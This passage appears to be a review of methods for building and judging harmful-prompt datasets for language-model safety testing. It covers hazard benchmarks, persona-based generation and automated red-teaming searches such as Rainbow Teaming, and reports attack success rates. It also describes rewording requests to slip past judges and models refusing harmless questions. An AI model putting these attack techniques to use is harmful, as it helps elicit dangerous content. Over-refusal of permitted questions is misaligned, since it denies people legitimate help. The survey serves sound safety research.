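For *When Medical Safety Alignment Fails*, Li, Sun and colleagues (2026) had several leading language models draft candidates for a set of 1,100 dangerous medical requests, 110 in each of ten categories. They report that raw drafts were often medically implausible or "overly explicit", so people removed or rewrote them over several rounds. This is direct evidence that recent generators still write blatant prompts in specialist fields, although the researchers do not say how many drafts were too explicit.

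The best target models handled most of the finished requests safely. With GPT-5 as the judge, GPT-5.5 gave unsafe responses to 4.1% and DeepSeek-V4-Pro to 7.8%, while OpenBioLLM-8B, a small medical model, did so for 61.8%. The low rates may reflect better safety training, or the rewritten requests may still be easy to recognise as harmful. About 82% are labelled "high" or "critical" severity, and such severe requests are probably easier to spot.

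### Hazards from official lists

*SoSBench* takes its specialist knowledge from regulations. Experts extracted the terms classed as dangerous in hazard lists from the US government, United Nations agencies and other international bodies. They then looked up synonyms, abbreviations and technical names in reference databases, because many of the official terms were familiar to laymen.

The team put the terms into sentence templates, some taken from AdvBench and others written with domain experts, drawing on real incidents. GPT-4o-mini then rewrote the prompts for variety but kept the technical terms. Three small models answered each prompt, and a classifier checked whether the answers were harmful. A term remained eligible for more prompts until all three models had answered one of its prompts harmfully. The finished set has 3,000 prompts, 500 in each of six fields.

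This method lets a small generator write about hazards it might never have mentioned otherwise, but most of the knowledge it adds is terminology. Replacing a common name in an AdvBench sentence with a rare technical one can leave the request as blunt as before, and any judge that recognizes the name will detect the harm immediately.

*SoSBench* favours prompts that weak models answer, whereas *JMedEthicBench* kept questions that models refused, so subtle wording is no disadvantage in *SoSBench*. However, if none of the three small models gave a harmful answer about a term, the researchers dropped that term, reasoning that stronger models would either refuse or lack the knowledge too. This rule could remove the most specialist hazards, because a stronger model may well have knowledge that a model with eight billion parameters lacks.

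The researchers balanced the six fields but let the types of harm vary within them. They point out that chemistry seldom involves fraud or privacy, so forcing chemistry prompts into those categories would make them contrived.

GPT-5 judged responses from 26 general models against a written policy. The table gives the share of harmful responses for six of these models.

| Target model | Version | Chemistry | Pharmacology | All six fields |
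|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 12.2% | 41.8% | 20.4% |
| o3 | April 2025 | 15.2% | 42.4% | 23.6% |
| GPT-4o | November 2024 | 25.4% | 67.6% | 38.4% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | May 2025 | 34.2% | 63.4% | 43.0% |
| GPT-4.1 | April 2025 | 31.4% | 85.0% | 50.3% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | March 2025 | 60.0% | 91.6% | 79.8% |

Claude Sonnet 4 had the lowest overall rate, 10.6%, when it reasoned before answering, and DeepSeek-R1 reached 84.9%. Newer models have replaced all of these, so the rates are a poor guide to current systems, but they do show how much a general test can miss. For example, GPT-4.1 gave almost no harmful responses to AdvBench, though a different judge scored that test.

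*SoSBench* suggests that models did worst on pharmacology because earlier tests covered it less. If so, this is the kind of damage we would expect when sets of harmful prompts cover subjects unevenly. Developers may also have trained their models to answer questions about controlled drugs, because doctors and pharmacists ask them every day. Every prompt in *SoSBench* is meant to be harmful, so the results cannot distinguish between these explanations.

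### Case reports, obstacles and expert ratings

In *SciHazard*, Li, Xiong and colleagues (2026) criticise earlier tests for putting the names of hazardous substances into templates. Their own set has 2,400 hazardous questions in 12 disciplines. For the seven disciplines that deal with physical things, they also took 1,548 controlled substances from regulations. Language models with access to reference material then identified the main technical obstacles to misusing each substance and wrote questions about overcoming an obstacle at a particular stage.

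Economics, law, sociology, psychology and computer science have no comparable list of dangerous objects. For these fields, the models drew harmful scenarios from material such as accounts of financial crises and cyberattacks, and looked for safeguards against them.

Asking about the obstacles a wrongdoer faces is a promising way to get subtle questions. Someone who wants to move a price with sham orders has to get past the exchange's surveillance, and the question about a standing order is about that obstacle and doesn't mention the goal. The approach still depends on what the models and their reference material contain, so a trick that no case report describes is unlikely to appear.

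The description "expert-labelled" overstates the experts' role. Three language models rated the severity of each question on a five-level scale, and human experts decided only ties and cases where a model refused to rate. Three doctoral candidates also rated answers to 173 questions, which took about an hour and a half per item. At that pace, one pass over all 2,400 questions would take about 3,500 hours.

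The main contribution of *SciHazard* for disputed requests is its score, which splits harm into parts:

*S* = *H* × *R* × (*E* + *N*)/8

*H* is the severity of the question, from 1 to 5. *R* is 0 if the target model refuses and 1 otherwise. *E*, from 1 to 4, measures how completely someone could carry out what the answer describes. *N*, also from 1 to 4, measures how much the answer adds to what is already public, including by assembling scattered facts. For a question of severity 4, a complete set of instructions that anyone could find online might get *E* = 4 and *N* = 1, for a score of 2.5. A vague answer containing a new and dangerous idea might get *E* = 1 and *N* = 4, for the same score, so a developer learns more from the separate values than from the score.

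The annotators agreed much more on *E* (0.811) and *N* (0.768) than on a single overall rating for harm (0.568), on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance. Much of their disagreement on the overall rating apparently came from weighing *E* and *N* differently. Agreement on the combined score was 0.832, but some of that is automatic because every annotator's total for a question uses the same severity *H*.

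Splitting the score also helped automated judges. The researchers altered critical values in harmful answers so the procedures would no longer work. The split score for these answers fell by 27%, while a model asked for a single overall judgement hardly changed its rating. A judge without domain knowledge apparently reacts to how dangerous a text sounds.

The score applies only to answers, so a developer unsure about a prompt could have a helpful-only model answer it in a secure setting and then score the answer. If the best available answer contains nothing beyond what is in a textbook, the prompt probably does not belong in the harmful set.

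*SciHazard* also gives a reason to distrust refusals as labels. On the same 2,400 questions, Llama 4 Scout refused 12.5% and o3 refused 82.2%. A filter that keeps only the questions that models refuse would therefore produce very different sets depending on which models the developer chose.

### Codes of professional ethics

A profession's ethics code covers harms that hazard lists leave out, such as breaches of confidentiality. In an early use of such a code, Han, Kumar and colleagues (2024) defined medical safety in *MedSafetyBench* by the American Medical Association's Principles of Medical Ethics and built harmful requests around that definition. GPT-4, a safety-trained model, wrote a subset of 450 requests in nine categories, so such models could do at least part of the writing. *JMedEthicBench* later applied the same idea to Japanese guidelines.

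Such a code has two drawbacks as a seed: it describes violations in general terms, and a generator can turn a violation into a request just by asking for help with it. In *Medical Red Teaming Protocol of Language Models*, Corbeil, Kim and colleagues (2025) reproduce one *MedSafetyBench* request that mentions both the misuse and the lack of consent. They also repeat earlier criticism that some of the benchmark's samples are unrealistic and that all take the doctor's perspective.

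Patients cannot violate a code written for doctors, but a model can still harm them, so Corbeil and colleagues wrote five policies for patients' questions, covering matters such as overconfident diagnosis and misinformation. For each policy, GPT-4o wrote 100 questions in a single response so that it could take its earlier questions into account. Another model scored the questions for quality, and the final set contained 466 of the 500.

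Many of these questions are subtle because the patient means no harm. The model may still cause harm by diagnosing or prescribing when it should send the patient to a doctor. It often doesn't need to refuse, and Corbeil and colleagues count a limited answer with warnings as safe. A developer who collects only malicious requests can easily overlook these harms.

Developers can also plan the wording in advance. *CARES* (2025), a medical test with over 18,000 prompts, combines eight safety principles with four levels of harm and four styles of request, including direct and indirect ones. That makes 128 combinations with about 140 prompts each. The plan reserves a share of the prompts for indirect requests, but someone still has to check that the generator wrote them indirectly.

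### Personas

A persona is a description of an imaginary person that the generator writes as. It could help with wording and content, because a bookkeeper and a student would ask about invoices differently.

The best figures come from simulated forum comments. Lee, Shin and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Static Benchmarks*, gave three models discussion threads from Reddit and had each write 3,000 harmful comments. The models saw only the thread in one condition, and in the other they also received a persona, which combined a profile of the user's background and interests with a strategy for trolling, such as provoking people with a sensitive topic.

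| Generator | Persona | Overlap between comments (lower is better) | Distinct words ÷ all words | Vocabulary | Entropy of harm types |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B | no | 3.877 | 0.039 | 4,044 | 2.251 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | yes | 1.699 | 0.051 | 6,776 | 2.699 |
| DeepSeek-Llama 70B | no | 1.750 | 0.065 | 4,394 | 2.596 |
| DeepSeek-Llama 70B | yes | 1.208 | 0.076 | 6,890 | 2.765 |
| GPT-4o | no | 2.259 | 0.078 | 4,707 | 2.485 |
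| GPT-4o | yes | 1.522 | 0.066 | 6,902 | 2.766 |

Personas improved every measure except GPT-4o's ratio of distinct words to all words, which fell, probably because GPT-4o wrote more. Longer texts repeat more words, and dividing vocabulary by the ratio suggests that GPT-4o wrote about 60,000 words without personas and 105,000 with them. Llama's ratio rose even though it also wrote more, which is better evidence of variety than its larger vocabulary.

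The increase in entropy is less impressive because Lee and colleagues randomly assigned each persona one of six trolling strategies. This assignment spread the comments over several types of harm, much as a seed taxonomy would.

Personas also seem to have reduced refusals. In a second experiment, which used categories of abuse instead of trolling strategies, GPT-4o refused so often without personas that its comments contained only 152 distinct words, compared with 2,152 with personas.

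Four automated detectors caught an average of 13.5% of the trolling comments, compared with 24% and 29% in two existing trolling datasets. These detectors mainly target hate and abuse, so their policies may not cover much trolling. A developer who kept only the comments they flagged would still lose most of the set.

A forum comment differs from a request to an assistant, and a trolling strategy is easier to describe than a fraudster's plan. Personas for specialist requests would need professional detail that the generator may not have. If a profile contains only the word "trader", the model has to guess what traders ask about.

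### What judges fail to recognise

In *AutoRed*, Diao, Mou and colleagues (2025) gave their generator only personas, with no sample requests, to keep new prompts from resembling old ones. They then asked eight models whether each prompt might lead to an unsafe answer.

Of the eight models tested, GPT-4o recognised 70.2% of the 820 prompts in the harder set, Claude 3.5 Sonnet 41.6%, Llama 3 70B 16.0% and DeepSeek's chat model 7.8%. All eight recognised between 76% and 100% of the prompts in four older sets.

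These rates show how strongly a judge can distort a set. Suppose a developer combines equal numbers of prompts from this harder set and from StrongREJECT, one of the older sets, and keeps only those the judge labels harmful. The harder prompts would make up 41% of the result with GPT-4o as the judge, 14% with Llama 3 70B, and 7% with DeepSeek's model.

The low recognition rates may owe as much to selection as to personas or the absence of samples, because Diao and colleagues selected the prompts with a trained scoring model. Some of the prompts may also be harmless, in which case a judge was right to pass over them. All eight models date from 2024 or earlier, and current judges may do better. A developer can test a current judge by having specialists write a few dozen subtle prompts and counting how many it keeps.

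### Requests from real users

Real users make requests, and use wording, that a language model would not generate. Rao and colleagues took 944 harmful and 944 harmless prompts, about 2% of their 86,759 training items, from two public collections of conversations with AI systems, LMSYS-Chat-1M and WildChat.

They relied on OpenAI's moderation system to separate harmful prompts from harmless ones, and did not audit its labels as they did the labels for synthetic data. The system is weak at detecting subtle harm. In their test on model responses, it scored 46.6 out of 100 for detecting harm, while GPT-4 scored 91.3. If it does as badly on prompts, the 944 it labelled harmful are mostly blatant, and some subtle ones may be among those it labelled harmless. A classifier trained on these labels would then learn to let subtle harmful requests through.

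Even a good judge would struggle to find rare harms in ordinary traffic. Suppose one conversation in 10,000 contains a specialist harm, so a million conversations contain 100. A judge that detects 70% of these and wrongly flags 1% of the rest will flag 70 harmful conversations and about 10,000 harmless ones. An expert would have to read roughly 144 flagged conversations to find each harmful one.

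Real traffic is probably more useful as a source of style than of harmful content. A developer could combine the length, tone and spelling of real questions with topics from regulations or case reports. The developer wouldn't have to find many rare requests, but would still need another source for the harmful content.

### When annotators disagree

People often disagree about whether a prompt is harmful, even outside specialist fields. In Rao and colleagues' test set, three annotators labelled each item. Their agreement was 0.72 on whether a response was a refusal but only 0.55 on whether a prompt was harmful, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. A majority vote settles the label, but the label is the same whether the annotators split two to one or all agreed.

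Better-informed annotators would remove some of this disagreement, and showing them context would remove more. When Lee and colleagues showed annotators each comment in its original thread, agreement reached 0.70, though the task was easier because the harmless comments came from agents told to be helpful.

Some of the disagreement would remain even among perfect annotators, because people with different intentions can write identical text. Suppose that of every 100 people who ask when a company requires a second signature, 98 are bookkeepers and two are planning a fraud. Neither "harmful" nor "harmless" is correct for all 100, and even an expert cannot tell from the text which two are planning the fraud.

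Annotators who disagree about a person's motives can still agree on how a model should respond, so a developer can label the response that the prompt calls for. Li, Sun and colleagues attach an expected safe behaviour to every request, such as refusing dangerous details or directing the user to medical care. For the second-signature question, the label might allow a general explanation of approval limits but rule out help with finding a particular company's threshold.

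The label should also record who is asking and what they said earlier, if the prompt includes these details. If annotators still disagree, the developer can keep the split vote and use the prompt to train a cautious answer instead of a refusal.

### What a harmless counterpart adds

A harmless counterpart is a request that resembles a harmful one but should be answered. Without counterparts, a classifier can get a perfect score by flagging every request that contains technical terms. If each of 100 hazardous questions is paired with a harmless counterpart that uses the same terms, that classifier's accuracy drops from 100% to 50%.

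*SciHazard* includes 600 harmless questions that use the same alarming vocabulary as the hazardous ones but ask about defence, detection or emergency response. Gemini 3 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4.6 both refused 54.5% of the hazardous questions, but Gemini refused 18.3% of the harmless ones and Claude refused 74.8%. A developer who looked only at the hazardous questions would have judged the two models equally cautious. Like Claude, GPT-5.4 refused harmless questions more often than hazardous ones (26.0% against 18.8%), which suggests that it was responding partly to vocabulary.

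Rao and colleagues use two kinds of safe counterpart. Some only look unsafe, like a programmer's question about killing a process, and others discuss sensitive topics in an acceptable way. The second kind is more useful for specialist harms, because a compliance officer needs to discuss market manipulation.

Harmless counterparts can teach a model new shortcuts. If every harmless question mentions defence or detection, a model may learn to approve any request that contains those words. Adding a job title has the same weakness, because anyone can claim to work in compliance. Varying what the person wants to know is safer. For example, a writer can pair a question about why exchanges monitor cancelled orders with one about how to stay below a particular exchange's alert threshold. The two share a topic and most of their vocabulary, and neither depends on who claims to be asking.

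## Does quality-diversity search reach what plain generation misses?

Quality-diversity search keeps the best example found for each cell of a grid instead of one best example overall. If the grid lists harm categories, the search has to look for examples in all of them, including those a generator would rarely produce on its own. It covers the listed categories well, mostly because the grid specifies them. There is little evidence that it finds harms missing from the grid or harms that the judge cannot detect.

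### What happens when only success counts

Researchers turned to quality-diversity search because generators trained only to elicit harmful responses tend to repeat themselves. In reinforcement learning, a program rewards the generator based on how harmful the target model's response is, which trains it to write more prompts like those with high rewards. The reward doesn't penalize repetition, so a generator that finds one effective prompt can keep producing it.

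Perez and colleagues measured this on a DeepMind chatbot. They also penalised the generator for straying from its original way of writing and varied the strength of that penalty. For comparison, they scored questions that paid human adversaries had written for an earlier project.

| Source of the questions | Offensive replies | Overlap between questions (lower is better) | Unique three-word sequences |
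|---|---|---|---|
| Plain generation | 3.7% | 42.3 | 70.5% |
| Reinforcement learning, strong penalty | 13.9% | 51.8 | 60.5% |
| Reinforcement learning, medium penalty | 27.7% | 79.3 | 33.3% |
| Reinforcement learning, weak penalty | 42.3% | 84.4 | 23.3% |
| Human adversaries | 11.7% | 48.5 | 69.1% |

With the weak penalty, 78% of the questions contained the word "invisible", because asking people what they would do if they were invisible often drew an offensive reply. The strong penalty struck a much better balance. Its questions drew offensive replies nearly four times as often as plain generation and were about as varied as the human-written ones. Plain generation succeeded only 3.7% of the time, but half a million questions still produced 18,444 offensive replies. A developer who can run that many attempts may not need to train the generator.

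A generator can also narrow without succeeding. In *Explore, Establish, Exploit* (2023), Casper, Lin and colleagues trained a small generator to draw toxic text from GPT-2, an early OpenAI model. Their reward included a term for diversity among the prompts in each batch. Without this term, the generator wrote prompts made up almost entirely of "would" and "you", and none of the resulting text was toxic. With it, an average of 31% was toxic, compared with under 1% when GPT-2 wrote without a prompt, but the prompts still kept returning to a few subjects, such as women, gay people and the police.

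Newer models also come to write a narrower range of prompts. In *Attacker Diversity Reduction in Adaptive LLM Red Teaming*, Tava (2026) trained a 14-billion-parameter generator against a smaller target model that was learning to refuse the successful prompts. Tava rewarded the generator only for success. After each update, the generator wrote eight prompts for each of 26 harmful requests from AdvBench, and Tava measured the average distance between the embeddings of prompts written for the same request.

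| | Run 1 | Run 2 | Run 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of the initial spread kept | 0.63 | 0.61 | 0.63 |
| The same, comparing prompts of similar length | 0.71 | 0.68 | 0.72 |
| First attempts that succeeded, before training | 4% | 0% | 0% |
| First attempts that succeeded, after training | 85% | 58% | 77% |
| Share of successes using the most common approach | 79% | 63% | 32% |

Part of the loss of spread occurred because the prompts grew longer during training, and longer texts have more similar embeddings. The spread still fell in every run after Tava adjusted for length. The decline was uneven, and in two runs the spread first rose well above its starting level. Tava also decided when to stop after seeing that the spread had fallen, which may exaggerate the result.

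All three runs lost about the same amount of spread, but the last row shows that the first ended up relying on one approach while the third divided its successes among several. Embedding distance alone would not have shown that difference.

This experiment measures variety within each request, not across harm categories. If the generator had chosen its own subjects, it might have written many prompts about insults and few about fraud, but AdvBench supplied the 26 requests, so the experiment cannot test this.

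### How the search works

Jean-Baptiste Mouret and Jeff Clune introduced the standard algorithm, MAP-Elites, in 2015. *DéjàQ* (2026), which uses it to write training questions for language models, describes the version for grids made of named categories. The developer places some starting examples in their cells. The program picks one at random, changes it, works out which cell the new version belongs in, and scores it. If that cell is empty or holds a lower-scoring example, the program puts the new version there. Over many rounds, each cell keeps only the best example found for it, even if other cells hold examples with much higher scores.

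Samvelyan, Raparthy and colleagues (2024), in *Rainbow Teaming*, were the first to apply this family of methods to attacks on language models. Their grid had 100 cells. One axis had ten harm categories, such as self-harm, fraud and terrorism, and the other had ten ways of phrasing a request. A generator wrote the starting prompts from scratch. Each round then went as follows:

1. The program picks a prompt at random from the grid to serve as the parent.
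2. It picks a different cell as the destination, favouring cells whose current prompts work poorly.
3. A language model, the mutator, rewrites the parent to fit the destination's harm category, then rewrites it again to fit the destination's phrasing.
4. The program discards the new prompt if its wording is too close to the parent's.
5. The target model answers the new prompt, and a judge compares this answer with the answer to the destination's current prompt.
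6. If the judge finds the new answer more harmful, the new prompt replaces the old one. If the cell was empty, the new prompt takes it without a contest.

MAP-Elites changes an example and then assigns it to a cell, whereas Rainbow Teaming chooses the cell before the mutator writes the prompt. Samvelyan and colleagues give three reasons for choosing the cell first: the program does not need a classifier, which might misclassify prompts; the mutator cannot skip whole categories; and the program wastes less effort on cells that already hold a good prompt.

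An instruction-tuned Llama 2 70B was both mutator and judge. After 2,000 rounds, GPT-4 rated the target's response unsafe for about 92% of the 100 prompts found against Llama 2 7B and Llama 3 8B, and for 98% of those found against Mistral 7B and Vicuna 7B. All four targets are old and small, so the rates are a poor guide to current models.

GPT-4 counted any unsafe response as a success, even one in another category. Llama Guard, a safety classifier, counted a response only if it violated the category of the prompt's cell, and it still rated 95% of the Llama 2 7B prompts successful. That is good evidence that the prompts mostly stayed in the categories they were written for.

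The method takes a lot of compute. Most experiments processed 16 prompts at a time, so 2,000 rounds produced about 32,000 candidates for 100 cells, or 320 per cell. A run typically took about two days on a large cluster. Even so, Samvelyan's doctoral thesis, *Robust Agents in Open-Ended Worlds* (2024), reports that the method helped evaluate and improve the safety of Meta's Llama 3.

### A tried cell may still be empty

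Choosing the target category first ensures that nearly every category gets some attempts. Suppose a program makes 500 attempts and picks one of 100 cells at random each time. Each cell has a 0.99⁵⁰⁰ chance, or about 0.66%, of never being picked, so on average 0.66 of the 100 cells go untried. A plain generator with no list of categories might produce prompts about some harm only 0.1% of the time. It would then have a 0.999⁵⁰⁰ chance, or 61%, of producing none about that harm in 500 prompts.

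But not every attempt produces a working prompt. Suppose attempts at one difficult cell succeed one time in ten. Each of the 500 attempts has a 1% chance of going to that cell, and so a 0.1% chance of producing a working prompt there. The chance that the cell still has no working prompt after 500 attempts is again 61%, so the grid no longer has an advantage over the plain generator.

Giving weak cells more attempts recovers most of the missing coverage. Suppose one attempt is enough to fill each of 90 easy cells, but each attempt at the ten difficult cells has a 10% chance of success. Five attempts at every cell would leave 59% of the difficult cells without a working prompt. If the search instead tries every cell once and uses the remaining 400 attempts on the ten difficult cells, each of those gets 41 attempts and only 1.3% of the difficult cells stay empty.

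A developer can get this benefit without evolution by working through a seed taxonomy and requesting prompts until each category has enough. The case for quality-diversity search therefore depends on whether rewriting old prompts works better than asking for new ones.

### What rewriting old prompts adds

Samvelyan and colleagues tested this by comparing the full method with two simpler ones. One wrote every candidate from scratch for its cell, and the other rewrote old prompts but never moved them to a different cell. The full method had a higher attack success rate against Llama 2 7B than either. The researchers argue that a prompt that works for one harm often needs only small changes to work for another, so success in one cell helps the program fill neighbouring cells.

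Both simpler methods used the same grid, so they also covered the same categories. The comparison shows that rewriting across cells finds prompts that work better, but not that it reaches categories the others miss.

The researchers do report coverage for another task, writing trivia questions that the target model answers wrongly. The grid had 400 cells, defined by topic, question word and length. The full search filled 97% of them, leaving about 12 empty, and writing from scratch filled 90%, leaving about 40 empty. Most of the extra gaps were among short questions, so the difference was more in length than in topic.

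Rewriting probably helps less with specialist harms. A mutator can reuse the phrasing of a prompt about invoice fraud in one about market manipulation, but the original prompt contains nothing about how exchanges watch for cancelled orders, so the mutator would have to supply that information.

Rewriting can also produce near-copies, because a prompt that works in one cell can spread to many others. Samvelyan and colleagues measured this by switching off the wording check in step 4. The attack success rate rose from 92% to 99%, but the overlap between prompts rose from 0.42 to 0.79, on a scale where 1 means complete overlap. Without the check, the grid could have all 100 cells full and look balanced by category even though many of the prompts were versions of one idea.

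The check removed about 24% of the candidates. It compares each prompt only with its parent, so it can miss a similar prompt in another cell. It also compares words, so a reworded prompt can pass even if the idea is the same.

### Keeping more than one prompt per cell

A grid that holds one prompt per cell yields a small set. In Rainbow Teaming, the whole fraud category gets ten prompts. *RainbowPlus* (Dang, Ngo and Hy, 2025) removes this limit. Its judge gives each answer a probability of being unsafe instead of comparing two answers, and every prompt whose answer scores above 0.6 stays in its cell. The mutator writes up to 20 candidates per round, and the program can score them all at once.

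After 1,000 rounds against Ministral 8B, a small model from Mistral, this method kept an average of 10,418 prompts, while Rainbow Teaming kept 100. Dang and colleagues report that the two methods' prompts were about equally diverse, both scoring roughly 0.84 out of 1. However, they calculated diversity for a variant that keeps only the best prompt in each cell, because the calculation is slow for large sets. The score doesn't show whether the full set of 10,418 prompts is varied, and the roughly 100 prompts in an average cell could be very similar to each other.

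The same variant's most striking result was a 95.55% success rate against Ministral 8B with starting prompts from Do-Not-Answer, compared with 54.36% for Rainbow Teaming. Choosing the best of many prompts per cell would raise the rate in any case. The search judge and the final test classifier were also two sizes of Llama Guard 3, so they may make the same mistakes. On HarmBench, Dang and colleagues report an average success rate of 81.1% across 12 target models, 3.9 points above the best competing method.

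Their results for Rainbow Teaming itself show how a program can try cells without really filling them. With one set of starting prompts, its success rate against Google's Gemma 2 9B was only 2.84%, yet a count of occupied cells would have suggested full coverage. The original experiments had far higher success rates, but they used a much larger mutator, twice as many rounds and different targets.

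Keeping every successful prompt can also reintroduce category drift, because cells where more candidates pass the threshold end up with more prompts. Rainbow Teaming avoids this by keeping one prompt per cell. A developer who wants a large set without this drift can cap the number of prompts per cell and direct further attempts to cells below the cap.

### Rewarding novelty without a grid

A developer can also reward the generator directly for writing something new. Hong, Shenfeld and colleagues (2024), in *Curiosity-Driven Red-Teaming for Large Language Models*, kept a record of every prompt the generator wrote during training. A new prompt received a higher reward if it differed from the earlier ones in wording and in embedding. The reward also depended on how harmful the target's response was, and it included a bonus for randomness and a penalty like the one Perez and colleagues used.

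The prompts were more varied than those from ordinary reinforcement learning, and they drew at least as many toxic responses. Making the generator's word choices more random also increased variety, but by much less. Hong and colleagues suggest that the record of past prompts explains the larger gain, because a random generator can still repeat the same few ideas.

They also found 196 prompts that drew responses a classifier called toxic from Llama 2 7B, a target that had scored 0% on a standard toxicity test. The generator was a version of GPT-2 with only 137 million parameters. Some of the 196 look like mistakes by the classifier, which weakens the result. When one prompt asked about playing college football, the target replied that it was not a real or safe activity, and the classifier gave this odd but harmless answer a 51% chance of being toxic. Another ordinary question, about becoming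 a doctor, drew an answer that scored 94%.

A novelty reward could in principle lead a generator to a harm that nobody listed, which a fixed grid cannot do. But because it rewards new text, a generator can earn it without finding a new harm, either by moving to a new subject where the classifier makes mistakes or by putting an old request in unfamiliar words. It also doesn't guarantee prompts in any particular category, so a developer who needs prompts on self-harm would have to check whether the generator had written any.

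### Gaps in the grid

The grid is a taxonomy, and the search can fill only the cells it defines. Samvelyan and colleagues acknowledge that their categories are fixed in advance. Their list has no category for market manipulation, which would have to go under fraud, and none for breaches of privacy. They also say the method is unlikely to produce a prompt for a specific purpose, such as a fake news article about a particular person.

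A finer grid needs more candidates. Replacing the ten harm categories with the 2,940 subcategories of *HaloGuard 1.0*, while keeping the ten ways of phrasing, would give 29,400 cells. At 320 candidates per cell, the search would need about 9.4 million candidates, or about 940,000 without the phrasing axis.

The axes also determine what kind of variety a full grid represents. *T-MAP* (2026) applies the method to agents, models that carry out tasks with software tools, and keeps harm category as one of its two axes. *Quality-Diversity Evolution for Discovering Diverse Vulnerabilities in LLM Safety* (2026) labels its cells by features of the attack, so it could fill its whole grid with prompts about a single harm. Such a grid may help someone study how a model fails, but it does not counter category drift.

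*Incremental Speciation in Evolutionary Red Teaming of Large Language Models* (2026) replaces the grid with groups of prompts that have compatible text, so new groups can appear during the search. However, two prompts with similar wording can concern different harms, so a developer would still have to label the results by category.

Rainbow Teaming's grid has no axis for explicitness. A developer could add one with three levels, for open, ambiguous and veiled requests, which would bring the grid to 300 cells. The judge would still determine which prompts stay in each cell.

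### When the mutator refuses

If a mutator refuses a category, that category's cells can stay empty, just as a safety-trained generator leaves gaps in an ordinary prompt set. Samvelyan and colleagues filled all 100 cells, but they used broad, familiar categories and gave the mutator examples to follow.

Refusals may also go unnoticed. An empty cell accepts the first candidate, so under these rules a refusal from the mutator could fill it as if it were a prompt. The program would label the refusal with the cell's category, because nothing checks whether a candidate fits the cell it was written for. Diluted prompts can get in the same way. A later prompt will usually replace such an entry, but only if the mutator writes a better one.

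Tava used a simple safeguard, a program that rejects any prompt that opens with a stock refusal. It would not detect dilution.

### What the judge can recognise

The search keeps the prompts its judge picks, even when the judge is wrong. Samvelyan and colleagues tested a version that kept the prompt with the higher Llama Guard score instead of asking a judge to compare two answers. The resulting prompts did better when rated by Llama Guard but worse when rated by GPT-4, so the search had partly optimized for one classifier's scores. It also stalled, because once a prompt had the highest possible score, nothing could replace it. *RainbowPlus* also relies on scores but avoids stalling by keeping every prompt above the threshold.

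The number of successes also depends on the judge. In a separate test, Samvelyan and colleagues wrote 1,000 prompts aimed at 100 specific harmful requests. Llama Guard found at least one success for 41 of the requests, but the test's own classifier found one for only seven. In a cybersecurity version, automated judges rated every prompt successful against all four targets, while human expert evaluation gave success rates between 80% and 94%.

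Rainbow Teaming's judge has one advantage over the filters discussed earlier. It compares only the target's answers, not the prompts, so subtle wording does not count against a prompt. A blatant request that the target refuses will lose to a veiled one that it answers.

But the answer has to look harmful. Under the judge's instructions, offensive language, encouragement of crime and step-by-step criminal instructions count against a response. An answer to the question about when a company requires a second signature contains none of these and would look like bookkeeping advice, so the prompt would lose to almost any openly criminal request that the target model answered. The search can find disguised versions of obvious harms, but it will tend to discard questions whose answers are harmful only if someone misuses them.

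### Weak points and realistic requests

A search that rewards successful attacks steers toward the target model's weak points, which may have little to do with what users ask. The clearest sign is that the prompts work unevenly on other models. Samvelyan and colleagues tested the prompts from each finished grid on the other targets, with four attempts per prompt and Llama Guard as the judge.

| Search aimed at | Llama 2 7B | Llama 3 8B | Mistral 7B | Vicuna 7B | GPT-4o |
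|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 95% | 57% | 64% | 67% | 48% |
| Llama 3 8B | 36% | 90% | 82% | 75% | 66% |
| Mistral 7B | 1% | 10% | 96% | 65% | 12% |
| Vicuna 7B | 3% | 16% | 93% | 93% | 41% |

Prompts found against the safer Llama models usually worked on the weaker ones, but prompts found against Mistral almost never worked on Llama 2. A search against a weak target probably stops improving once easy prompts succeed. A developer who uses those prompts to test a stronger model could conclude that it is safe in all ten categories, when the prompts were just too easy to refuse.

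The target can also change after the search ends. *Tournament Informed Adversarial Quality Diversity* (2026) points out that these red-teaming methods improve only the attacks. If the developer retrains the target on the prompts, as Samvelyan and colleagues did, its weaknesses change and the old grid no longer shows them.

The finished grid gives equal space to each of ten ways of phrasing a request. Real users almost certainly do not use all ten equally often, so the grid is a badly skewed sample of user traffic. That may be acceptable to a developer who wants a model to withstand determined attackers, but more rounds of the same search are unlikely to find the quiet, ordinary questions that plain generation misses.

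Better starting prompts might help quality-diversity search reach what plain generation misses. Rainbow Teaming can begin with an existing collection, so a market-surveillance officer could write 50 questions for the mutator to vary. The developer should store the originals separately, because the search will overwrite any that lose a comparison, probably starting with the dullest.

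## Does a better-spread prompt set make a safer model?

A better-spread prompt set probably does make a safer model, but the evidence is much stronger for testing than for training. A test with too many blatant prompts can make a model look safer than it is, because models refuse such prompts more readily than subtly worded ones. Training on too many blatant prompts could also make a model less safe, if it learns to refuse certain words and then answers harmful requests that lack them. Experiments support parts of this explanation, but the closest thing to a direct test of category balance in training found only small gains.

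### How drift changes a test score

Let *aᵢ* be the attack success rate in category *i*, the share of prompts in that category to which the target model gives a harmful response. The overall rate on a test is Σᵢ *sᵢaᵢ*, while the rate on the intended mix would be Σᵢ *rᵢaᵢ*. The error due to category drift is the difference:

Σᵢ (*sᵢ* − *rᵢ*)*aᵢ*

If the model does equally well in every category, this error is zero however far the set has drifted. Drift makes the model look safer than it is only when the scarce categories are the ones where the model does worst. That is plausible if developers train and test on similar sets, and it would fit the high rates of harmful responses on pharmacology in *SoSBench*.

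The smallest category in the earlier five-category set has 20 of the 540 prompts. If a model gives harmful responses to 5% of the prompts in categories A, B and C, 20% in D and 40% in E, its overall rate on that set will be 8%. The rate would be 15% if each category had the same number of prompts.

A developer can correct this without writing new prompts by calculating a rate for each category and averaging the rates with the intended weights. The correction is less precise when some categories have few prompts. With 8 harmful responses to 20 prompts, the true rate in category E could be anywhere from about 22% to 61%. Reweighting also can't correct for an empty category, or for blatant wording unless someone has labelled the prompts by explicitness.

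### What happens without the obvious words

Blatant wording can distort a score far more than that. In *Intent Laundering*, ten models gave harmful responses to an average of 3.86% of AdvBench's original prompts and 87.54% of the same prompts rewritten without overt cues. On HarmBench, the average rose from about 11% to 79%.

The cues may not account for the whole increase. The rewriting changed more than single words, and some of the other changes could have made models more willing to answer. A useful control would be to rewrite the prompts just as heavily but leave the cues in.

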